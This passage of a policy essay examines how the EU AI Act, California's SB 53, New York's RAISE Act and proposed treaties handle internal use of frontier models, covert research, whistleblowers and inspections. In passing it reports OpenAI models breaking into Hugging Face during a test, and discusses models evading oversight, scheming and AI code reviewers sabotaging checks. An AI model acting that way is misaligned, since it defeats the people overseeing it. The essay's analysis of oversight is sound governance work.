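Kwon and Casper also find that European officials would receive only a general description of a developer's safety procedures for a purely internal model. The detailed report, with test results, is due when the developer places the model on the market. This seems inconsistent with their broader reading of the Act, because if internal use counts as placing a model on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. Until a regulator or court decides, a developer can argue that it may wait to submit the detailed report.

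### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer that deploys a frontier model must first publish a transparency report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and any role outside evaluators played.

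The law imposes separate duties for internal use. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review those assessments before they release a model or "use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their internal-use assessments every three months, though they may propose another reasonable schedule.

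According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, but lawmakers replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries.

SB 53 does not define "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees who use a model, the number of hours it runs or how much the company depends on its work. A developer might reasonably say that ten researchers testing a model were not using it extensively, even if they were designing its successor.

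The quarterly schedule leaves another gap. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more than the January assessment found. Because the company sets its own criteria for when a change requires a new disclosure, it may not have to tell anyone until the next summary.

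Developers must report critical safety incidents sooner, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. The law also protects employees who work on such risks if they report them. Their reports may be the most likely way for California to learn of a problem that a company leaves out of its summary.

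### New York and the proposed federal law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of its duties match California's, including the quarterly summaries, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent to California's protection for employees who report problems. The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

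The RAISE Act adds one duty that applies before research begins. A large developer must register with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew the registration every two years. Registration will show officials which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are using internally, because companies register themselves rather than their projects.

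The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, much more than California or New York can expect to see in a summary. But its main penalty would be a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. Officials would also have to know about a model before they could ask for it. A developer that used a model only internally could therefore ignore the law for years if no employee spoke out.

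| Rules | Before research begins | During research and internal use | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No approval needed | Risk assessments and serious incident reports, if internal use brings the model under the Act | Detailed report to officials |
| California SB 53 | No approval needed | Review before "extensive" internal use, quarterly confidential summaries, incident reports | Public transparency report |
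| New York RAISE Act | Registration of the developer | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports | Public transparency report |
| Proposed federal act | No approval needed | Code, data and weights on request | Ban on release if the developer hasn't complied |

None of these rules lets an official refuse an experiment before it starts, which is consistent with leaving research unrestricted. The rules are weak on internal use, where a model may already be doing important work and officials depend on what its developer chooses to tell them.

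### Trust without much verification

Assessments of SB 53 differ on how useful the summaries are. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praises the annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". Kwon and Casper argue, in effect, that regulators learn only what companies tell them, since developers send summaries without the underlying test data and neither California nor New York has an independent way to check them.

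*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviews the law a year after California passed it. The report describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies gain the power to check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

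Singer and colleagues treat basic questions about California's law as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They say California must strengthen the system of outside evaluation, make sure the state hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They still consider the law a critical first step because it produces evidence for later rules.

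That defence is fair, since a state that receives regular summaries can at least notice when a company's account changes. But the summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether they are any good. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that checking them would be hard. METR spent eleven weeks with private data before it questioned Anthropic's account of the models the company had in July. An official with only a summary would have had little chance of reaching the same view.

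### Safeguards before internal use

A more direct remedy is to require developers to complete the checks before their staff start relying on a model. Under METR's 2025 proposal, companies would, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. They would also forecast a model's abilities before training it, and secure their existing weights before building anything more powerful.

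Stix and colleagues turn this into a procedure. A company would first test a new model for scheming and put controls in place to limit the damage if the tests missed something. It would then give each employee only the access their work requires. A dedicated team would monitor how people used the model, and a separate board would supervise decisions to deploy it internally. Before internal use began, the company would write a system card like the ones it now publishes at release and share it with selected staff and government agencies.

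The system card is probably the most valuable part, because it would give someone outside the company a description of the model while the company could still change its plans. The board would add less if all its members worked for the company, since it wouldn't provide external oversight. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies energy supplies and better security in return for sharing this information.

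It is hard to say when internal use begins. A model may start as one researcher's experiment and be writing code for half the company a month later, without anyone deciding to deploy it. The term "widespread" is no clearer than California's "extensively".

Kwon and Casper offer two ways to define when checks are due. Under the first, they would be due once the company relied on the model's work, gave it access to sensitive systems or ran it with fewer safeguards than the public version. The second limits the total computing power the company may use to run the model before completing the checks. The first follows the danger more closely, but officials would have to rely on what the company told them. The second is easier to measure, but a weak model could exceed the limit doing routine work, while a strong one might do something dangerous well below it.

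A combination looks better than either alone. The limit on computing power would apply even to a company that never admitted to relying on a model, and it could be set high enough to exempt small experiments. It would have to count all versions of a model together, or a company could avoid it by making a slightly different copy each week. Kwon and Casper also suggest continuous records of each change to the model and its permissions, so that an inspector could see how small changes added up.

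Developers may object that these precautions would slow them down while their rivals carried on. Kwon and Casper answer that companies already take similar precautions for models they sell, and should do the same for comparable models they use internally. This answer is persuasive for tests that a company would have to run anyway. But a model often changes between its first internal use and its release, so the company would have to repeat some of the work.

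Testing also involves running the model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, so a rule requiring tests before internal use would not have prevented the break-in. A company needs to secure its test environment before it knows whether the model is safe to use elsewhere.

### Using only released models for research

A proposal from November 2026 would go further and let developers use only released models for their own research. If Anthropic wanted Model 2 to help build Model 3, it would first have to release Model 2.

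This would close much of the gap. Outside researchers could test the model that was speeding up the company's work, and duties that apply at release would apply before the model contributed to its successor. No company could gain from months of private use. The rule would also be simple to state, since everyone can see which models are on sale.

The main objection to this rule is that it would hasten release. A developer that needed its newest model for research would want to put it on sale as soon as possible, perhaps after less testing. People who wanted to use the model for cyberattacks or other crimes would also get it sooner. The rule might put the public at greater risk, even if it made the company's research slower and safer.

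This objection is strong under current American law, because no regulator has to approve a release. California requires a developer to publish a report before a release, but not to get approval. If a regulator could block unsafe releases, a company would gain little by rushing. The rule would then depend on a licensing system that the United States doesn't have.

A company could also release a model in name only, by selling it to three customers at an enormous price, or release a restricted version and keep using a helpful-only version internally. The rule would need to specify how many outsiders must have access and whether they must get the same version. Requiring the helpful-only version would force companies to sell models without safeguards, which would be worse than the problem the rule was meant to solve. The rule would also need an exception for safety research, since nobody can test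 an unreleased model without using it.

A waiting period avoids most of these problems. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Either wait would delay the use of a new model to build a stronger one, whether or not the company had released it, so the company would have no reason to hurry the release.

A 60-day wait could have kept one generation of models from speeding up the next, while a 14-day wait would have made only a small difference. If Anthropic finished Model 2 in mid-July, a 14-day wait would have let it use the model to help build Model 3 from the end of the month. A 60-day wait would have delayed that until mid-September, when Model 3 was finished or nearly finished. However, Amodei's proposal would apply only to much more capable models, and a developer could dispute whether a particular model was capable enough.

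The wait would begin when training ended, and normally only the developer would know that date. METR's staff inside Anthropic could probably confirm the date there, but a developer that admitted no outsiders could use the model from the first day and announce the model three months later.

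## Detecting research that nobody has declared

A covert project is harder to check than a known developer that misstates when it finished a model, because whoever runs the project hides it from the people enforcing a restriction. Few rules restrict capabilities research today, so most secret work is legal, and outsiders look for it mainly to learn how far AI has advanced. A moratorium or treaty would work only if they could find it.

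### What a project leaves behind

A project's electricity use is a rough guide to how visible it is. One server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few kitchen ovens. Including cooling and networking, a data centre uses about 1.4 kilowatts per H100. The 1,000 chips that Barnett's trend implies for a typical innovation in 2028 would draw about 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million H100s. Running that many H100s would take about 38 gigawatts, more than Britain uses on average, though newer chips would need less.

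*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* collects the usual reasons to doubt that a company could hide the automation of its own research. The computing and energy needs are hard to conceal, a large staff is likely to leak, and foreign spies would probably find out. The company might also need to train its models on interactions with customers, which it couldn't get while keeping the models secret. These are good reasons to think nobody could hide a frontier project for long. They hardly apply to three people with one server, but such a group can't learn which of its ideas work at scale.

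A state with a secret data centre of moderate size is more worrying than either. Scher considers such data centres the hardest problem in verifying a restriction on research, because a project could use them both to test ideas and to run AI systems that generate new ones. Such a project would currently need rare human experts as well as chips, but it would need only the chips if AI systems learn to do the experts' work.

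### Searching for a hidden project

Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best.

A whistleblower can reveal things that satellite images cannot show, such as a project's purpose, the names of its staff and the contents of its documents. Whistleblowing works best against companies, whose employees can resign and find other jobs, and worst against a state that watches its staff closely. It intrudes very little on privacy, because nobody has to monitor anyone. Scher wants secure, anonymous channels and generous rewards. His model is the programme run by the American financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret state laboratory is unlikely to pay a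 fine that an informant could share, so he also suggests granting asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Intelligence agencies can begin with known companies and researchers. They can look for payments for rented chips, track hiring, intercept messages and talk to people close to the work. Most of what they find will be circumstantial. To discover a state project that nobody suspects, they must first work out who might be running one, as they did with secret weapons programmes. Scher thinks AI research is harder to find than those programmes were, because only its chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

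Some intelligence methods intrude on privacy far more than others. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared work. The same practice would catch academics who break a ban on principle and publish their results, without intruding on anyone. Intercepting the private messages of thousands of researchers is probably the most intrusive measure on Scher's list. States can more easily accept monitoring from a distance. Arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START allowed each side to watch the other with its own satellites and sensors, and forbade interference with them.

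Investigators can compare what people say in interviews with documents and other people's accounts. Interviews suit companies and researchers whom the authorities already know. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but this would also silence anyone with information about that government. United Nations inspectors in Iraq had this problem in 2002 and 2003, when many scientists refused to speak to them without a witness or a tape recorder.

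Search warrants can produce stronger evidence, because researchers usually write down their ideas and experimental results. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve each search. That would guard against a government that goes easy on its own laboratories and against foreign inspectors who want to look at everything. Because a search requires a named suspect, it exposes only that suspect's trade secrets and private correspondence, but it can't find a project that nobody has yet suspected.

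The other measures on the list play a smaller part:

- **Orders from the top.** Leaders can tell officials to report secret projects even if a superior ordered the work. In 1973 the director of the CIA told all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter, and their replies filled almost 700 pages.
- **Sting operations.** Police pose as the organisers of a covert project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to sell. They may also tempt people who would never have acted alone.
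- **Lie detection.** Better tests would make interviews and official denials more credible, but current ones are poor at screening large groups.

Screening a large group for a few offenders can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. In 2003 America's National Research Council illustrated this with hypothetical polygraph tests on 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag nearly 1,600 innocent people. A programme to screen everyone able to contribute to frontier AI research would face similar numbers.

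False alarms can do serious damage. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Western agencies concluded that the country had hidden weapons programmes, partly because a defector codenamed Curveball had made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Investigators later found no such programmes. A reward or an offer of asylum gives people a reason to invent claims as well as to tell the truth, so anyone who acts on a report of a secret AI project needs a second source.

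### How likely someone is to talk

The logic of the unilateralist's curse also applies to secrecy, but here it works in the public's favour because one person who objects to the secrecy can end it.

If each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, a project with 200 participants has an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and a project with ten has a chance of about 10%. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, and then of combining two of the changes.

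| Case | People who could expose it | Assumed chance for each, per year | Exposed within one year | Exposed within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large project | 200 | 1% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Very loyal staff | 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 63% |
| Only 20 people know the purpose | 20 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| AI systems do most of the work | 10 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| AI systems and very loyal staff | 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

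In this example, dividing a project so that most people see only their own part helps keep it secret as much as a tenfold increase in loyalty would. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. But someone who knows only one part can still report that something odd is going on, so the real chance of exposure is higher than the table shows.

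Automation looks like the most serious change, since it removes potential whistleblowers without requiring anyone to be more loyal. It can't remove all of them, because people still have to build a data centre, supply its electricity and repair its machines, and someone has to pay them.

The chance of exposure also depends on whether people decide independently to talk. Suppose that in half of all covert projects nobody would ever talk, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of talking each year. The average is still 1%, but a project with 200 people now has only a 49% chance of exposure within a year. A state that can frighten or reward its whole workforce can therefore hire more people with little added risk of exposure, if they all stay silent for the same reason.

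### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme was much larger than any programme in the table, and it stayed secret for about fifteen years. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing such weapons. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and had no inspection system. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

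Soviet leaders expanded their programme after signing. Within about two years they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. Together with military laboratories, it worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases at dozens of sites. Historians' estimates of the programme's workforce in the late 1980s range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000, depending on which institutes they count.

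The West had an early warning when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Reports reached an émigré magazine in West Germany that autumn, and the American government demanded an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this believable, and outsiders argued about it for more than a decade.

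The decisive evidence came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the size of the programme. Britain and the United States privately confronted the Soviet leadership, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Another senior official, Kanatjan Alibekov (now known as Ken Alibek), emigrated to the United States in 1992 and gave more detail. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end.

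These dates allow a rough check on the assumed 1%. If the programme employed an average of 20,000 people for the fifteen years before Pasechnik left, it had one decisive defector in 300,000 person-years. That is about 0.0003% per person per year, roughly 1/3,000 of the assumed rate. The rate for a Californian company is surely much higher, because most people in the Soviet programme knew only part of the truth, could not travel abroad and had no safe way to report anything. But the Soviet case is the better guide to a covert state project, and it gives little reason to expect that somebody will speak up in time.

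Satellite pictures of Soviet biological weapons sites showed buildings that might have been vaccine factories, and even an anthrax outbreak did not settle the question. It took Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector from the programme, to explain what the buildings were for. A data centre is similarly ambiguous, because nobody can tell from above whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

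### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, was meant to avoid the weakness of the biological treaty. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as abusive, so no single ally of the accused can block it.

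No country has demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention in the almost thirty years since the treaty took effect. The United States has publicly accused Russia for years of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme, but has never demanded an inspection there. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish and has made the suspect look innocent. The accused country may also respond by demanding an inspection of its own.

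The right to request an inspection may deter some cheating even if nobody uses it, because a government planning a secret plant has to consider the risk of one, though nobody can measure this effect. But each year without an inspection makes the first request look more like a hostile act, so governments probably become less likely to make one.

Scher uses the convention as a precedent for short-notice searches in AI. The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the right is untested and because the host country can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Chemical residue lasts much longer than that, but research files might not. An AI agreement would need faster access, and it should probably include some visits chosen by lot, so that a visit did not amount to an accusation.

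### How much compute could stay hidden

The most detailed public estimates of what a covert AI project could achieve come from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China slow AI down together. The two governments control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through the sales records of the companies that design and make them. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5% of chips and that 1.5% would stay hidden. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

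The underlying estimate assumes that the United States enforces the deal competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal starts. China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous proof (an 80% confidence interval). The scenario has about 200 million H100 equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them. The median is 1.5 million, which does not account for the chance that somebody detects the project later.

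Chip smuggling provides an outside check. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American defence think tank CNAS, cites six news outlets that independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling to China, totalling tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024. One order reportedly involved 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. This makes the lower half of the range quite plausible. However, a treaty would be enforced much more strictly than export rules were in 2024, and reporters did learn of these sales.

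A covert project's speed would depend partly on how many chips it had hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that with ten times less compute for research, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go six times slower (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). In the part of the scenario about a Chinese covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while legal research has about 100 million. If the same relationship holds across this 200-fold gap, the covert project would move about 60 times more slowly than legal research, with a range of 18 to 120 times. With the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden chips, three times as many, it would move about 26 times more slowly, which is less than half the slowdown.

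The covert project would do better than this in practice, because it could read what legal researchers publish. *Introducing Plan A* puts the project's intelligence explosion more than a decade away, which leaves a long time for somebody to notice it. A project running on 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized power station produces. If just ten people each had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, there would be a 63% chance of exposure within ten years. In the scenario, better lie detectors and new ways of checking AI systems make the AI Futures Project very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. It is less sure without that technology, but still thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of this size.

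One critic of the estimate could not see why a covert project would need until about 2044, when the scenario's open race would have produced superintelligence around 2031, a year after the pause begins. The critic found this especially odd because full transparency would give the project nearly every new method. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is the main driver of progress and doesn't leak as ideas do. That answer fails if researchers find the far more efficient training method that other critics expect. *Introducing Plan A* partly concedes this, saying that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement that depends on checking will hold, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines.

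Another critic considers covert projects less of a threat than the scenario suggests. He thinks espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing one, and points out that chips tend to fail after about five years, so a project cut off from suppliers would shrink. He also thinks governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would be too frightened to cheat. A defender of the plan replies that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain from going slightly above it. The Soviet Union's record supports the defender, since its leaders signed a ban on a weapon that could have killed their own people and then built more of it.

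The AI Futures Project says its members disagreed about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain. The estimate is reassuring only while research needs enormous compute and governments know where the chips are. An efficient new method would undermine it even if the inspectors made no mistakes.

### What AI workers may report

Detecting undeclared research depends heavily on people who speak up, so it matters whether the law protects them. The main laws differ in which workers and complaints they cover.

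| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 |
| California's general labour law | All employees | A suspected breach of any state or federal law or regulation |
| New York's general labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
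| American securities law | Employees of listed companies, and people who report to the SEC | Fraud on investors and breaches of securities rules |
| EU whistleblower directive, for AI since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |

SB 53 is the only American law in the table written for AI, and it covers few people. An engineer who designs training methods may know more about a secret project than anyone on the safety team, but SB 53 doesn't cover that engineer, who would have to rely on the general law. For the staff it covers, SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to send a monthly update to anyone who uses it. Protected employees can also report to California's attorney general or federal authorities, but the law doesn't protect them if they go to a newspaper.

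New York's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap that the RAISE Act leaves, and it covers more people than SB 53 does. No comparable law protects AI workers in every state, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report security weaknesses or serious dangers. IFP's proposals on automated AI research include federal whistleblower legislation.

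Most whistleblower laws protect reports that somebody is breaking the law or endangering the public. An employee usually couldn't prove that secret capabilities research does either. If a company promised to disclose its large experiments and then ran one in secret, an employee who revealed it might be exposing a trade secret rather than a violation. Securities law could help if the company had made the promise to investors, and that possibility matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public.

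Contracts can also stop employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. A company that is serious about a voluntary norm could write permission to raise such concerns into its contracts and name the outside assessor who would receive the reports.

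None of this would cover the staff of a secret state project. American intelligence employees, for example, have some protection if they report wrongdoing to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. But they could go to prison for telling a foreign inspector about a classified AI laboratory, even if the laboratory broke a treaty their government had signed.

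## Checking laboratories and chips that have been declared

A declared organisation is a laboratory or company that inspectors know about and that has accepted their checks. Inspectors don't have to search for it, but they do have to establish what its people and chips are doing. That can be hard, because the same staff and machines can switch from permitted to forbidden work within a day.

Inspectors need to know that a company ran the jobs it reported, and that those jobs account for all of its computing time. A company that reported 90% of its computing truthfully could still do a lot with the other 10%. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats self-reporting as no substitute for outside checks. It favours checks on compute, because large clusters are much easier to observe than data or algorithms.

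### MIRI's draft agreement

Barnett and Scher work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has written detailed rules for inspectors to enforce. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet and that their numbers are guesses.

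They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The draft limits compute instead.

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report beforehand, written approval, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. Developers could keep using those models, but could use no more than 10²³ operations to train any of them further.

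For a run in the middle band, a developer would have to show the inspectors its code and training data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and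 expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

The limits on compute would leave a lot of research untouched, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. Better methods would then weaken the limits. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations would match a present-day run of 10²⁴ after a little over four years.

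For this reason the draft also restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. Work on a specific use, such as diagnosing disease, would stay unrestricted as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

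A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would draw these lines. A council above it would at first consist only of the United States and China, either of which could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could move a line at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

How hard this is to enforce depends on how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people at a few companies, but tracking 70,000 would mean following many researchers whose work has nothing to do with superintelligence.

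### Checks inside a laboratory

Scher lists twelve checks for declared organisations in his 2026 paper, and some of them follow a project from its plan to its publication.

The laboratory would first register its research plan with the inspectors, mainly to prevent accidental violations. Registration would also remove the excuse that a violation was accidental. If inspectors later found banned work, either they had misjudged the plan or the laboratory had avoided registering it, and avoiding registration would itself be a serious violation. Registration works less well when nobody can tell where an idea will lead.

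Once work began, full-time auditors inside the laboratory could attend meetings, ask why a team had suddenly changed direction, and compare what people told them with the records. These auditors would come from the verifying body, unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, whom the company invited.

A few auditors can't read all the code a large laboratory writes, so an AI system would screen it, along with experiment logs and research documents. It could tell inspectors that a piece of code contained a new training algorithm, for example, without revealing anything else. Scher considers automated review one of the best ways to monitor a declared organisation. But inspectors would need proof that it covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer. They would also have to trust the reviewer not to sabotage the check. False alarms could be a burden too. If a laboratory made 20,000 code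 changes a day and the reviewer wrongly flagged 1% of them, somebody would have to look at 200 harmless changes.

Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly sign a statement that no banned research was under way or planned. A dishonest manager would have to either persuade all of them to lie or keep them from finding out about the research. Hiding the research is easier, so Scher expects these statements, though cheap, to be ineffective against a skilled opponent. They would work better if the signatories could inspect projects outside their own division.

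Finally, the laboratory would submit its results before publishing them. This can stop a dangerous method from spreading, but the laboratory would already have it. It would also change how computer scientists work, since many share code publicly while a project is in progress. This requirement might be unconstitutional in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

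Other checks on the list are more intrusive. Inspectors might oversee monitoring software on researchers' work devices, or require researchers to work in secured rooms without their phones. Scher warns that some of his 28 mechanisms may turn out to be undesirable, and that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He doesn't say which ones he would drop, but the monitoring software and secured rooms seem the most likely candidates, because they expose everything a person does at work to catch a few kinds of experiment.

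### What a nuclear inspector can see

The closest precedent for resident auditors is in the American nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, began stationing full-time inspectors at power plants in 1978. It places two at each plant, according to Scher and colleagues.

A nuclear inspector can enter the control room, read the pressure and temperature, watch operators test a pump, and compare all of this with the limits in the plant's licence. The reactor changes little from month to month, and its fuel is a physical material that inspectors can count.

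The chips in an AI data centre look the same to an inspector whatever they are computing. A banned training method might be a few lines of code among millions, and no instrument measures how capable a model is becoming. Researchers can also memorise the most important idea and take it elsewhere. But inspectors have one advantage, because computers can record nearly everything they do, and software can search the records.

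Even inspectors with good access may still not understand what they see. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Inspectors had known that rust and acid deposits kept clogging filters at the plant, but they hadn't worked out the cause. AI inspectors would face more ambiguous signs and have much less experience of what failure looks like.

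### Checks on the chips

Inspectors can also check the machines directly. The simplest rule would let chips run only approved models. A list of permitted models would be safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can show that a powerful model is unable to do AI research. But each chip would need a secure mechanism for verifying which model it was running. The nearest precedent, copy protection for films and music, has a poor record.

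Reviewing large training runs seems more promising. Before a run, inspectors or their software would check the code for undeclared methods. Scher values this check especially because it could also catch a covert project that tested ideas on its own hidden chips and then borrowed a large, monitored cluster to apply them. Gundlach and colleagues' work supports his view, since the innovations they found most valuable help mainly in large runs, which are also the easiest to monitor.

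Smaller experiments are harder to police. Software can classify a job by its power use, its memory traffic and the organisation running it. This may be enough to tell training from the ordinary use of a finished model, because training needs much faster connections between chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell from ordinary use, because a model spends much of that training producing answers, as it does for customers. Power readings also don't reveal a model's purpose, since a permitted medical model and a banned general one could produce nearly the same readings.

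Inspectors could also scan what people ask AI models and what the models reply, to catch an AI system doing banned research itself. AI companies already scan for requests about biological weapons. But users can disguise their requests, and running a model takes so few chips that the scan would have to cover almost every cluster.

| Check | Closest existing practice | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
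| Registered plans | Clinical trials | Faster review, and a way to predict where research leads |
| Resident auditors | Nuclear power plants | Inspectors who understand frontier research |
| Automated code review | Software that finds bugs and security flaws | Proof that it sees all the code and can't be fooled |
| Signed statements | Quarterly certification of company accounts | Ready to use, but weak against liars |
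| Review before publication | Secrecy rules for nuclear weapons and some patents | Rules for code that researchers share as they work |
| Approved models only | Copy protection | Chips that can prove what they are running |
| Review of training runs | Code review, in part | Agreement on which methods are new and matter |
| Monitoring for experiments | Cloud providers' searches for hidden cryptocurrency mining | A reliable way to recognise a banned experiment |

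### Plan A's monitored data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies on many of the same checks but would let AI development continue. Countries would register their chips and declare their data centres. New training would then pause while devices that each side had installed in the other's facilities confirmed that the chips were running only finished models. Training would later resume under the plan's capability limit and publication rules.

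Such declarations would cover nearly all AI compute if Kokotajlo's estimate of 99% is right. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the cost of the first monitoring equipment as single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% on the price of each new data centre. That would add $10 million to $100 million to the price of a $10 billion centre. The companies involved can afford this, though the figures don't seem to include the inspectors' wages or the cost of waiting for their approval.

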